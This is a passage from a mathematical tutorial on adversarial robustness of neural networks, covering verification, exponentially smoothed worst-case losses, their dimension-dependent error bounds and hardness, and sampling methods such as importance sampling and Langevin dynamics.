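1. Run PGD from more starting points until the best loss stops improving.
2. Change the loss, for instance from cross-entropy to the margin, and aim at each wrong label in turn.
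3. Try a search that uses only the network's outputs. This helps most when there are few inputs. In the competition, a search of this kind called SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations in the aircraft networks, four more than PGD, but only 203 of 662 in the sentence classifiers with 30 inputs.
4. Compute a linear relaxation for every input that has survived. This takes well under a second on small networks and may settle many cases. SuperSimple proved 120 of the malware properties without splitting, one fewer than the winner.
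5. Run an exact verifier on what remains, or on a random sample if there are too many inputs. If the network is too large, train a smaller one of the same kind and compare the searches with exact answers there.

Maleki and Adibi automate the later steps by passing an input to a slower verifier only when a faster one fails. In their experiments, the average computation is highest at intermediate radii, where many inputs are too close to the limit for the fast verifier to decide.

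A random sample also bounds how often the search misses a violation. If an exact verifier proves robustness for 300 randomly chosen inputs on which the attack had failed, then with 95% confidence the attack misses a violation on fewer than 1% of such inputs, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. Inputs that the verifier leaves undecided count as possible misses. Testing on the smaller network can expose a weak search but gives no such bound, because a search that works there may still fail on the large network.

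### Reporting an open bracket

For a single input, an open bracket might show that the largest loss is between 4 and 6. The network then passes if the permitted loss is 7 and fails if it is 3. If the permitted loss is 5, the result is undecided.

For a dataset, one can report the share of inputs that a verifier proved robust, the share on which a search found a wrong answer, and the share that neither method settled. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a stronger attack finds more wrong answers. Anyone reporting these shares should therefore state the attack, the number of steps and restarts, the perturbation set and the verifier's time limit, so that readers can judge how thorough the search and verification were.

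The undecided share can be large enough to change a comparison between networks. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks that α,β-CROWN tested at radius 2/255, with 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. It proved the first network robust on 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true figure is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the second, wider network, it proved 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The first network has the higher proved accuracy, but the second may be more robust.

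## Replacing the maximum with an exponential average

For large networks, the bounds from searches and verifiers often don't meet. Smoothing avoids the search. It replaces the maximum with an average over the whole perturbation set in which the largest losses dominate. With $\theta$, $x$ and $y$ fixed, write $L(\delta)$ for the loss at the change $\delta$ and $M$ for its maximum. The smoothed maximum at temperature $\tau>0$ is

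$$M_\tau=\tau\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim U}\big[\exp(L(\delta)/\tau)\big],$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution on $\Delta$. At $\tau=0.1$, a change with a loss of 2 has about 22,000 times the weight of a change with a loss of 1. The logarithm and the factor $\tau$ convert the result back to the scale of the loss, so a loss that equals 2 everywhere has a smoothed maximum of 2.

### Choosing a distribution instead of a change

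The formula comes from a modified problem in which the attacker chooses a probability distribution over changes, rather than a single change, and is scored on the average loss. The maximum stays the same, because an average can't exceed the largest loss, and a distribution that always picks a worst change attains it. The average loss is linear in the distribution, so every local maximum is also a global one, but the attacker now has infinitely many unknowns.

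Piat and colleagues make this problem solvable by charging the attacker for concentrating the distribution. Let $p(\delta)$ be its density relative to the uniform one, so that $p=1$ everywhere means uniform. The charge is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{E}_U[p\ln p]$, which is zero for the uniform distribution and $\ln(1/v)$ for one spread evenly over a share $v$ of the perturbation set. For a single point it is infinite. The attacker maximises

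$$\mathbb{E}_U[p\,L]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_U[p\ln p].$$

The solution is the Gibbs distribution, with density

$$p_\tau(\delta)=\frac{\exp(L(\delta)/\tau)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_U[\exp(L/\tau)].$$

To check this, take logarithms to get $L=\tau\ln Z+\tau\ln p_\tau$, and put this into the attacker's score:

$$\mathbb{E}_U[p\,L]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_U[p\ln p]=\tau\ln Z-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_U\!\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_\tau}\right].$$

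The last expectation is the divergence of $p$ from $p_\tau$, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the only solution, and its score is $\tau\ln Z$, the smoothed maximum.

The four-input network shows the effect of the temperature. To keep the sums short, suppose that only the 16 corners of its box are allowed:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Smoothed maximum | Probability of the global maxima | Probability of the false maxima |
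|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (plain average) | 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3.31 | 24.5% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 4.22 | 73.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.48 | 99.96% | 0.03% |

No run can get stuck at $(1,1,0,0)$, because the formula includes every corner at once. In the full box, the width of a peak matters as well as its height. For small $\tau$, the integral of $\exp(g/\tau)$ is about $e^{6/\tau}\tau^4/81$ near $(1,0,1,0)$ and about $e^{4/\tau}\tau^4/4$ near $(1,1,0,0)$. The output falls off more slowly around the false maximum, which raises its weight relative to the global maximum by a factor of about 20. At $\tau=0.2$, the difference in height favours the global maximum by a factor of 22,000, so it still has far more weight, but this may not hold at temperatures near 1.

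Smoothing also helps with the gradient in $\theta$. If the loss is differentiable in $\theta$, then so is $M_\tau$, even where several changes tie for the maximum, and its gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta L$ under the Gibbs distribution. In the four-input network with adjustable weights $a$ and $b$, when the search stopped at the false maximum, the training step left $a$ unchanged. Averaging over the corners at $\tau=1$ gives the gradient $(1.65,\,1.82)$, which is close to the true gradient $(2,2)$, so a training step lowers both weights.

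Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) show in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems* that the gradient of $M_\tau$ changes by at most $\beta+l^2/\tau$ per unit of distance in $\theta$, where $\beta$ is the corresponding bound for the loss itself and $l$ bounds the length of the loss's gradient. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the objective closer to the maximum, but it also raises this bound and can make the objective harder to train on.

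### The rise towards the true maximum

The average of $\exp(L/\tau)$ can't exceed $\exp(M/\tau)$, so $M_\tau$ never exceeds $M$. By Jensen's inequality, $M_\tau$ is also at least the plain average of the loss, which it approaches as $\tau$ grows.

Between these extremes, $M_\tau$ rises as $\tau$ falls. Piat and colleagues prove this from the attacker's problem: a lower temperature reduces the charge on every distribution, so the best achievable score can't go down. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which uses the same exponential average to train networks, computes the slope. In terms of $\tau$ it is

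$$\frac{dM_\tau}{d\tau}=-\,\mathbb{E}_U[p_\tau\ln p_\tau].$$

The smoothed maximum therefore changes quickly when the Gibbs distribution is concentrated in a tiny part of the perturbation set, and slowly when that distribution is still almost uniform.

It remains to show that $M_\tau$ gets all the way to $M$. For a small number $\eta>0$, let $v(\eta)$ be the share of the perturbation set on which the loss is at least $M-\eta$. These changes alone contribute at least $v(\eta)\exp((M-\eta)/\tau)$ to the average, so

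$$M-\eta-\tau\ln\frac{1}{v(\eta)}\;\le\;M_\tau\;\le\;M.$$

When the loss is continuous on a box or a ball, $v(\eta)$ is positive for every $\eta>0$. The logarithmic term therefore vanishes as $\tau$ falls to zero, leaving a gap of at most $\eta$. Since this holds for every $\eta>0$, the gap also goes to zero.

The Gibbs distribution concentrates around the worst changes for the same reason. Its probability of picking a change with loss below $M-\eta$ is at most $e^{-\eta/(2\tau)}/v(\eta/2)$, which goes to zero with $\tau$. How tightly it concentrates depends on the shape of the peak. If the loss falls with the square of the distance from an interior maximum, typical draws are within about $\sqrt\tau$ of the maximum in each coordinate, or 0.01 at $\tau=10^{-4}$. If it falls with the fourth power, the distance is about $\tau^{1/4}$, or 0.1. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate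 minimum* (2021) derives the rates for such flat optima, where the usual quadratic approximation fails.

### An error bound that grows with dimension

The inequality above is useful only with an estimate of $v(\eta)$. Piat and colleagues get one by shrinking the perturbation set $\Delta$ towards a maximiser $\delta^*$, so that each point keeps only a fraction $s$ of its distance from $\delta^*$. If $\Delta$ is convex, the shrunken copy lies inside it. The copy has a fraction $s^d$ of the volume of $\Delta$, and all its points are within $sD$ of $\delta^*$, where $D$ is the diameter of $\Delta$.

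Let $\omega(r)$ be the most that the loss can differ between two allowed changes at distance $r$ or less. Then the loss on the shrunken copy is at least $M-\omega(sD)$, and

$$M-M_\tau\;\le\;d\,\tau\ln\frac1s+\omega(sD).$$

Setting $s=\tau$ gives the bound of Piat and colleagues for temperatures up to 1:

$$M-M_\tau\;\le\;d\,\tau\ln\frac1\tau+\omega(\tau D).$$

A smaller copy stays closer to the maximiser but takes up less of the volume, and its volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Taking the logarithm turns this exponential dependence into the factor $d$. At $\tau=10^{-4}$, the first term is 0.007 for 8 inputs and 2.8 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. For comparison, a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten labels has a cross-entropy of 2.3.

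The choice $s=\tau$ is simple but somewhat arbitrary, because it treats the temperature as a pure number although it has the units of the loss. If the loss changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, the best choice is $s=d\tau/(\kappa D)$, as long as this is at most 1. It gives

$$M-M_\tau\;\le\;d\,\tau\left(1+\ln\frac{\kappa D}{d\,\tau}\right).$$

*Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2022) makes the equivalent choice in a related problem. Liu and colleagues independently derive a bound for the smoothed maximum that is also linear in $d$, up to logarithmic factors. If only $k$ changes are allowed, the worst one has at least $1/k$ of the weight in the average, so the gap is at most $\tau\ln k$ regardless of the dimension.

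### The mean absolute value

A simple loss shows that the dependence on dimension is real and not a weakness of the proofs. Let the perturbation set be the box $[-1,1]^d$ and the loss be the mean of the absolute values,

$$L(\delta)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d|\delta_i|.$$

In every dimension its maximum is 1, at the corners, and its average is ½. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the average splits into $d$ equal one-dimensional integrals:

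$$M_\tau=d\tau\,\ln\!\Big[d\tau\big(e^{1/(d\tau)}-1\big)\Big].$$

At $\tau=0.01$ this gives:

| Inputs $d$ | Smoothed maximum | Gap to the maximum | Bound on the gap with $s=\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.230 | 0.481 |
| 100 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 4.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 46.1 |

With 1,000 inputs, the smoothed maximum is almost the plain average, even though the temperature, $\tau=0.01$, is only 1% of the maximum. A uniformly random change has a loss of 0.5 give or take 0.009, and the share of the box where every coordinate is within 0.1 of $\pm1$ is $10^{-1000}$. The exponential weights are too small to make up for that region's tiny volume, so even changes drawn from the Gibbs distribution have an average loss of only 0.508.

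The formula depends on $d$ and $\tau$ only through their product. Keeping the same accuracy with 1,000 inputs as with one therefore requires lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.00001. When $d\tau$ is small, the gap is almost exactly $d\tau\ln(1/(d\tau))$, so any general bound must grow with the dimension. When $d\tau$ is large, the bounds are too pessimistic. For 100 inputs, even the best choice of $s$ gives a bound of 1.69, which is more than the whole range of the loss.

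Smoothing is less accurate when many inputs have to be right at the same time and each contributes only a little to the worst case. The number of inputs itself matters less. For the loss $|\delta_1|$, which depends on only one input, the smoothed maximum is 0.954 in any dimension. For the sum $\sum_i|\delta_i|$ instead of the mean, the maximum is $d$ and the smoothed maximum is $0.954d$, so the relative error stays at 4.6%.

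Image classifiers can be in this situation, as the linear score shows. Over a box of radius $\varepsilon$ its smoothed maximum is

$$w\cdot x+\tau\sum_{i=1}^d\ln\frac{\sinh u_i}{u_i},\qquad u_i=\frac{\varepsilon|w_i|}{\tau}.$$

When $u_i$ is large, input $i$ adds nearly its full effect $\varepsilon|w_i|$. When $u_i$ is small, it adds only about $\varepsilon^2w_i^2/(6\tau)$. In the earlier example of 784 pixels with weights of size $m$ and a radius of 0.25, the worst change adds $196m$ to the score. The smoothed maximum adds about $8m$ at $\tau=m$ and $165m$ at $\tau=0.01m$. The temperature has to be small compared with the effect of a single pixel, $0.25m$, rather than with the total.

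*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) finds the same transition for general losses when the radius and the temperature both go to zero. If the temperature falls much faster than the radius, smoothing adds a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient, as the true maximum does. If it falls much more slowly, the penalty is on the variance of the change in loss over random directions. Training with a small box and a moderate temperature therefore penalises something close to the average effect of noise.

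Other restrictions on the attacker's distribution give different averages. A quadratic penalty is numerically more stable at low temperatures and gives zero probability to every change whose loss is below some threshold. A cap on the density gives the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the perturbation set, which approaches the maximum only if $\alpha$ goes to zero.

### Minimisers of the smoothed objective

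Averaging $M_\tau$ over the data gives a smoothed version $R_\tau(\theta)$ of the robust objective $R(\theta)$. Piat and colleagues prove that the minimum of $R_\tau$ converges to the minimum of $R$ as $\tau$ falls to zero. If a sequence of minimisers of $R_\tau$ converges, its limit is a minimiser of $R$, and if $R has only one minimiser, the sequence always converges to it. These results require the parameters to lie in a closed and bounded set and the bound $\omega$ on the loss's variation to hold throughout that set.

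They use a general theory of convergence for optimisation problems, but the error bound gives most of the result directly. Let $h$ be the largest possible gap $M-M_\tau$ over all inputs and parameters, $\theta_\tau$ a minimiser of $R_\tau$, and $\theta^*$ a minimiser of $R$. Then

$$R(\theta_\tau)\;\le\;R_\tau(\theta_\tau)+h\;\le\;R_\tau(\theta^*)+h\;\le\;R(\theta^*)+h.$$

The parameters found by minimising the smoothed objective thus have a worst-case loss within $h$ of the best possible.

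At a fixed temperature, minimising the smoothed objective can select the less robust network. Suppose that network A has a loss of 1 on a millionth of the perturbation set and 0 on the rest, while network B has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. B is more robust because its maximum loss is lower. But at $\tau=0.1$, A's smoothed maximum is only 0.002, compared with 0.5 for B, so A is selected. At lower temperatures, A's smoothed maximum rises to about $1-13.8\tau$, which exceeds B's once $\tau$ is below 0.036.

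The theorem also concerns global minimisers over $\theta$, which nobody knows how to find for neural networks. It shows that the smoothed objective is the right one in the limit, but not how close training gets to that objective's minimum.

### The smoothed maximum is still hard to compute

Smoothing removes the inner maximisation from the formula. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the average can be as hard to compute as the maximum. A few lines of algebra on the satisfiability network prove this.

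If a formula with $c$ clauses is satisfiable, the maximum of Soltanalian's network is $c/3$. It is NP-hard to distinguish such formulas from those for which the maximum is at most $3c/10$. In the second case, the smoothed maximum is also at most $3c/10$, because it never exceeds the true maximum.

To get a lower bound for a satisfiable formula, we consider the inputs within $s\le\tfrac12$ of a satisfying corner in every coordinate. A clause contributes $\min(\bar v,\tfrac13)-\bar r$, where $\bar v$ is the average value of its literals and $\bar r$ is their average distance from a definite true or false.

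- If two or three of its literals are true at the corner, $\bar v$ stays at or above $\tfrac13$, so the contribution is $\tfrac13-\bar r$, which is at least $\tfrac13-s$.
- If only one is true and its distance is $r$, the contribution is the smaller of $\tfrac13-\bar r$ and $\tfrac13-\tfrac23r$, and again at least $\tfrac13-s$.

The whole output is therefore at least $c/3-cs$ on this small cube. The cube has a share $s^d$ of the box, and there are at most $3c$ variables, so

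$$M_\tau\;\ge\;\frac c3-cs-3c\,\tau\ln\frac1s.$$

With $\tau=0.001$ and $s=0.003$, the right-hand side is above $0.312c$. An estimate of the smoothed maximum with an error below $0.006c$ is therefore enough to tell the two kinds of formula apart. The gap between the two cases and the smoothing error both grow in proportion to $c$, so the same temperature works for formulas of every size. A fast method for computing the smoothed maximum this accurately at $\tau=0.001$ would solve an NP-hard problem, and a fast randomised method would do so with a small probability of error.

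Similar results exist in statistical physics, where the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is called the log-partition function or, up to sign and scale, the free energy. *Quantifying Variational Approximation for the Log-Partition Function* (2021) considers the colourings of a graph with $k$ points, and its inequality implies, in the notation used here, that the smoothed maximum cut is at most $k\tau\ln2$ below the true one. *The Mean-Field Approximation* (2018) proves that approximating the free energy is NP-hard for the Ising model, a standard model of magnets in which two-valued points interact in pairs. *Provable benefits of score matching* (2023) uses satisfiability formulas to show that no fast algorithm can estimate the log-partition function for $n$ variables with an error below $n\ln1.16$, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

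At high temperatures, the smoothed maximum is close to the plain average, so a modest random sample estimates it well. At low temperatures, almost all of the exponential average can come from a tiny part of the box that random samples miss.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing has a similar name but a different purpose. It replaces the classifier with a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input and answers with the label the original network gives most often. The resulting classifier comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common label appears with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change shorter than

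$$\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

in Euclidean length can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is 1.16. The guarantee holds for any network, however large. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used it to prove an accuracy of 56% on ImageNet photographs for changes of length up to 127/255.

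This guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the network inside it, whereas the smoothed maximum estimates the worst case of the network itself. The two averages also weight losses differently. If the averaged classifier averages the network's probabilities instead of its answers, its cross-entropy is $-\ln\mathbb{E}[p_y]$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Since the loss is $L=-\ln p_y$, this equals $-\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-L}]$, the exponential average with $\tau=-1$. This average gives the most weight to the smallest losses, while the smoothed maximum gives the most weight to the largest.

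Suppose that $p_y$ is 0.9 for 99% of the noisy inputs and 0.001 for the other 1%. The largest loss is 6.91, and the exponential average over the same noise at $\tau=0.1$ is 6.45. The averaged classifier's loss is 0.12, less than the plain average loss of 0.17. The 0.12 is the right figure for someone who deploys the averaged classifier, but it doesn't show that the original network has a high loss on 1% of the noisy inputs.

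Salman and colleagues argue that an attack on the averaged classifier should maximise $-\ln\mathbb{E}[p_y]$, not the average loss $\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y]$. Maximising the average loss is a search for inputs where the original network fails despite the noise, and earlier attacks based on it had not worked well.

### Sinkhorn robustness

The exponential average also appears in distributionally robust optimisation, where an attacker changes the distribution of the data instead of each input separately. The common Wasserstein version limits the average distance that the data move. If that limit is 0.1 and there are 100 images, the attacker may move one image by 10 and leave the rest alone, while a perturbation set of radius 0.1 limits every image to 0.1. Piat and colleagues show that the Wasserstein objective is at least as large as the robust objective with the same radius, and exceeds it by at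 most a constant times the radius if the loss changes at a bounded rate.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add an entropy term to the distance, which turns it into the Sinkhorn distance. For a budget $\rho$ and a moving cost $C(x,x')$, the attacker's best result is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\rho+\lambda\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\mathbb{E}_{x'}\exp\!\left(\frac{L(x')-\lambda C(x,x')}{\lambda\eta}\right),$$

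where $L(x')$ is the loss at the moved input $x'$, $\eta$ sets the strength of the entropy term, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving. The temperature is $\lambda\eta$, so it depends on a price that the optimisation chooses.

With $\eta$ fixed, more computation brings an algorithm closer to the minimum of the Sinkhorn objective, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a method that keeps $\eta$ fixed doesn't solve the original Wasserstein problem. Minimizing the Sinkhorn objective is still a reasonable goal in itself. Wang, Gao and Xie argue that the Sinkhorn version's worst-case distributions are more plausible than those of the Wasserstein version. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) develops algorithms that produce both the trained parameters and these distributions, which can be used in stress tests.

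Letting the entropy term vanish recovers the Wasserstein objective. Azizian and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of $d\,t\ln(1/t)$, where $t$ plays the role of the temperature, so the dimension enters in the same way as before. The Wasserstein objective still limits only how far inputs move on average, while the robust objective requires a strict limit on how far each input moves. Wang, Gao and Xie showed in 2024 that adding the entropy term under such a strict limit gives exactly the smoothed maximum.

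## Estimating the exponential average by sampling

The average inside the smoothed maximum has an exact formula for the mean absolute value and the linear score, but not for a neural network, so people estimate the network's average from the losses at randomly drawn changes.

### The best of N random changes

The simplest method skips the exponential average. Draw $N$ changes uniformly from the perturbation set, compute the loss at each, and keep the largest. Suppose that the worst change is at a corner of the box. The points that lie within a fraction $s$ of the box's side from this corner, in every coordinate, fill a share $s^d$ of the volume. On average one of the $N$ samples falls among them when $s^d=1/N$, so the nearest sample is typically at a distance of

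$$s=N^{-1/d}.$$

With $N=500{,}000$, this distance is 0.19 for 8 inputs and 0.98 for 784. With 784 inputs, even the nearest sample has some pixel almost at the wrong end of its range. Halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is a factor of 256 for 8 inputs and about $10^{236}$ for 784.

If the loss changes at a bounded rate, the error in the largest loss also shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. Piat and colleagues point out that this rate essentially cannot be improved without further assumptions about the loss.

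Random search has one guarantee that doesn't depend on the dimension. With 95% confidence, the highest-loss sample out of 500,000 is in the top six millionths of all allowed changes, ranked by loss. But a change can rank that high and still have a loss far below the maximum. In the linear example with 784 pixels, the worst change adds $196m$ to the score, while the best of 500,000 random changes adds about $19m$. For the thirty copies of the four-input network, the best of 500,000 random points reaches about 80, while a single run of gradient ascent typically reaches 150 and the maximum is 180.

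Random search works well with only four inputs. About one random point in a thousand gives the single four-input network a value above 5, so a few thousand points are enough to find a violation that half of all gradient runs miss.

### The Monte Carlo estimate and its error

A Monte Carlo estimate replaces an integral with an average over random samples. For uniform samples $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$, the estimate of the smoothed maximum is

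$$\hat M=\tau\,\ln\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(L(\delta_k)/\tau\big)\right).$$

Piat and colleagues bound its average distance from the true maximum $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat M-M|\;\le\;\underbrace{d\,\tau\ln\frac1\tau+\omega(\tau D)}_{\text{smoothing}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\tau\,e^{\Delta_L/\tau}}{\sqrt N}}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

The smoothing error is the one from the previous section. In the sampling error, $\Delta_L$ is the largest value of the loss minus its smallest. The exponential comes from the weights $\exp(L/\tau)$, which can differ by a factor of $e^{\Delta_L/\tau}$. An average of $N$ such weights can therefore have a relative error of up to about $e^{\Delta_L/\tau}/\sqrt N$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\tau$ turns this into an absolute error.

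The two errors don't offset each other. Smoothing lowers the value, and because the logarithm is concave, the estimate is on average lower still.

A lower temperature reduces the smoothing error but increases the sampling error exponentially. If $\tau=1/(\kappa\ln N)$, then $e^{\Delta_L/\tau}=N^{\kappa\Delta_L}$, and the sampling error goes to zero only if $\kappa\Delta_L$ is below ½. The temperature must therefore stay above $2\Delta_L/\ln N$. The table shows what this means for a loss with a range of 1 and 8 inputs:

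| Temperature $\tau$ | Samples that bring the sampling error down to $\tau$ | Smoothing error, first term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | $5\times10^8$ | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | $2\times10^{17}$ | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | $7\times10^{86}$ | 0.37 |

Halving the temperature squares the number of samples. A bound above 1 is uninformative because an estimate's error cannot exceed the range of the loss. Only the bound in the last row is useful, and it requires more samples than there are atoms in the observable universe.

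This schedule also requires knowing $\Delta_L$. Piat and colleagues offer $\tau=c/\ln\ln N$, which doesn't require it but is even slower. With $c=1$, the temperature is 0.39 at 500,000 samples and still 0.19 at $10^{87}$. They attribute these rates to the difficulty of approximating a maximum without assuming that the loss is smooth.

### Half a million samples at a temperature of 0.0001

Piat and colleagues used $\tau=0.0001$ and $N=500{,}000$ in their experiments on a classifier with 8 inputs. At these settings the bound gives no information about any loss. If the range of the loss is 1, the sampling error in the bound is about $10^{4336}$. The first part of the smoothing error is 0.007, so the bound exceeds any range smaller than that, and for any larger range the exponential makes the sampling error enormous.

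A simpler inequality describes what the estimate does here. The sum of the weights is at least its largest term and at most $N$ times that term, so

$$\max_k L(\delta_k)-\tau\ln N\;\le\;\hat M\;\le\;\max_k L(\delta_k).$$

At these settings $\tau\ln N$ is 0.0013, so the estimate matches the result of random search to within about a thousandth, and its accuracy follows the $N^{-1/d}$ rate. The gradient used in training is also effectively the result of random search. It weights each sample's gradient in proportion to $\exp(L(\delta_k)/\tau)$, so a sample whose loss is 0.001 below the best has a weight 22,000 times smaller, and usually the best sample alone determines the gradient.

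The method can still work for 8 inputs, because half a million random points cover the box fairly well. But the convergence proof applies to temperatures that fall slowly as the number of samples grows, and the experiment used a temperature far below that range.

### The mean absolute value again

The factor $e^{\Delta_L/\tau}$ is a worst case. Piat and colleagues note that the relative spread of the weights (the standard deviation of $\exp(L/\tau)$ divided by its mean) can replace it. We can compute this spread exactly for the mean absolute value on the box $[-1,1]^d$.

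Keeping $d\tau=0.1$ holds the smoothed maximum at 0.77 as $d$ grows. Since the weights are products over the coordinates, their mean square divided by their squared mean is also a product. Each coordinate contributes a factor of

$$\frac{(e^{20}-1)/20}{\big((e^{10}-1)/10\big)^2}\approx5.$$

About $5^d$ samples are needed before the standard deviation of the sample average is as small as the average itself. The last column shows what the estimate typically comes to with only 500,000 samples:

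| Inputs $d$ | Temperature | $5^d$ | Estimate from 500,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0125 | 390,000 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.005 | $10^{14}$ | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.001 | $10^{70}$ | 0.62 |
| 784 | 0.00013 | $10^{548}$ | 0.55 |

With too few samples, the estimate falls towards the plain average of 0.5. Repeating the calculation with fresh samples gives almost the same wrong value, so the results look stable.

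Gradient ascent solves this problem in one step. The loss increases away from zero in each coordinate, so a sign step of size 1 from almost any starting point ends at a corner, where the loss is 1. Uniform sampling provably converges, but it fails in practice on this easy example because it doesn't use the gradient.

### Drawing more samples where the loss is high

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that favours high losses and corrects for the bias afterwards. If $q(\delta)$ is the density of this distribution relative to the uniform one, then

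$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim U}\big[e^{L(\delta)/\tau}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\!\left[\frac{e^{L(\delta)/\tau}}{q(\delta)}\right].$$

The ideal choice is the Gibbs distribution. The fraction on the right is then the same at every $\delta$, so one sample gives the exact answer. But using it requires the value of $q$, which contains the average we want to estimate.

Sampling from a nearly correct distribution greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but with many inputs the number is still impractically large. For the mean absolute value, drawing from the Gibbs distribution at twice the temperature reduces the factor per coordinate from 5 to 1.32. The number of samples needed then falls from 390,000 to about 10 for 8 inputs, from $10^{14}$ to about 280 for 20, and from $10^{548}$ to $10^{96}$ for 784. Small mismatches in each coordinate multiply, which is the usual reason importance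 sampling fails in high dimensions.

The effective sample size is a standard check on the weights. For samples with weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one sample dominates. A low value means that the estimate depends mostly on a few samples and that more are needed.

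A high effective sample size is less informative, because the weights depend only on the sampled points. For example, the network from the previous section, whose loss is 1 on a millionth of the perturbation set and 0 elsewhere, has a smoothed maximum of 0.86 at $\tau=0.01$. A thousand uniform samples will almost certainly all have a loss of 0, so the estimate will be 0 even though the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible.

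### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics uses the gradient to reach high losses and random noise to leave local maxima. Each step is a gradient step plus Gaussian noise, followed by a return to the perturbation set:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\nabla_\delta L(\delta^t)+\sqrt{2\alpha\tau}\;\xi^t\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\xi^t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. At $\tau=0$ this is projected gradient ascent. For $\tau>0$, the distribution of $\delta^t$ approaches the Gibbs distribution as the number of steps grows and the step size shrinks.

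The average loss of Gibbs samples is a useful quantity in itself. It exceeds the smoothed maximum by $\tau$ times the divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the uniform one, and it can't exceed the true maximum, so it is the closer of the two to $M$. For the mean absolute value with $d\tau=0.1$, it is 0.90, compared with a smoothed maximum of 0.77. The smoothed maximum can be recovered by running the dynamics at several temperatures, since

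$$M_\tau=\tau\int_0^{1/\tau}\mathbb{E}_b[L]\,db,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b[L]$ is the average loss of Gibbs samples at temperature $1/b$.

For the mean absolute value, the noise and the gradient act on each coordinate separately. With a suitably scaled step size, the number of steps hardly depends on $d$, whereas uniform sampling needs $5^d$ samples.

### Barriers between maxima

Langevin dynamics becomes slow when it must cross a region of low loss. In the four-input network, a run that starts near the false maximum $(1,1,0,0)$, where $g=4$, can only reach a global maximum by passing through a point where $x_2=x_3$ or $x_1=x_4$. Where $x_2=x_3$, the output is $g=|x_1-x_2|+|x_2-x_4|+2|x_4-x_1|$. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a point where all three inputs are 0 or 1, and checking those points gives a maximum of 3. By symmetry, the maximum is also 3 where $x_1=x_4$. Every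 route from the false maximum to a global maximum therefore includes a drop in $g$ of at least 1. Even at the highest of these crossing points, the Gibbs density is $e^{-1/\tau}$ times its value at the false maximum, so the run reaches them correspondingly rarely.

For this network, we can also work out the average time to escape. At low temperatures and with small steps, it is about $\tfrac34\tau^2e^{1/\tau}$ units of time, where one unit is $1/\alpha$ steps:

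| Temperature $\tau$ | Average time to escape | Steps of size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 165 | 165,000 |
| 0.05 | 910,000 | $9\times10^8$ |
| 0.01 | $2\times10^{39}$ | $2\times10^{42}$ |

At $\tau=0.2$, the run escapes quickly and then spends about 99.9% of its time near the global maxima. Escaping helps even more with the thirty copies, where a million gradient runs will probably miss the maximum. In Langevin dynamics, each copy escapes its false maximum independently, and after about 25,000 steps at $\tau=0.2$, all thirty are usually on the right side of the pass. The noise keeps the loss near 156, but plain gradient ascent from there climbs to 180.

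If the temperature is too low, the run gets stuck behind barriers, and if it is too high, the samples spread over the whole box. A common remedy is to start at a high temperature and lower it slowly. The time to escape over a barrier of height $H$ at temperature $\tau$ grows like $e^{H/\tau}$, so after $t$ steps the temperature should still be at least about $H/\ln t$. Uniform sampling has a similar logarithmic limit, with the range of the loss in place of $H$. For the thirty copies the range is 180 and the barrier is 1, which explains much of the difference between the two methods.

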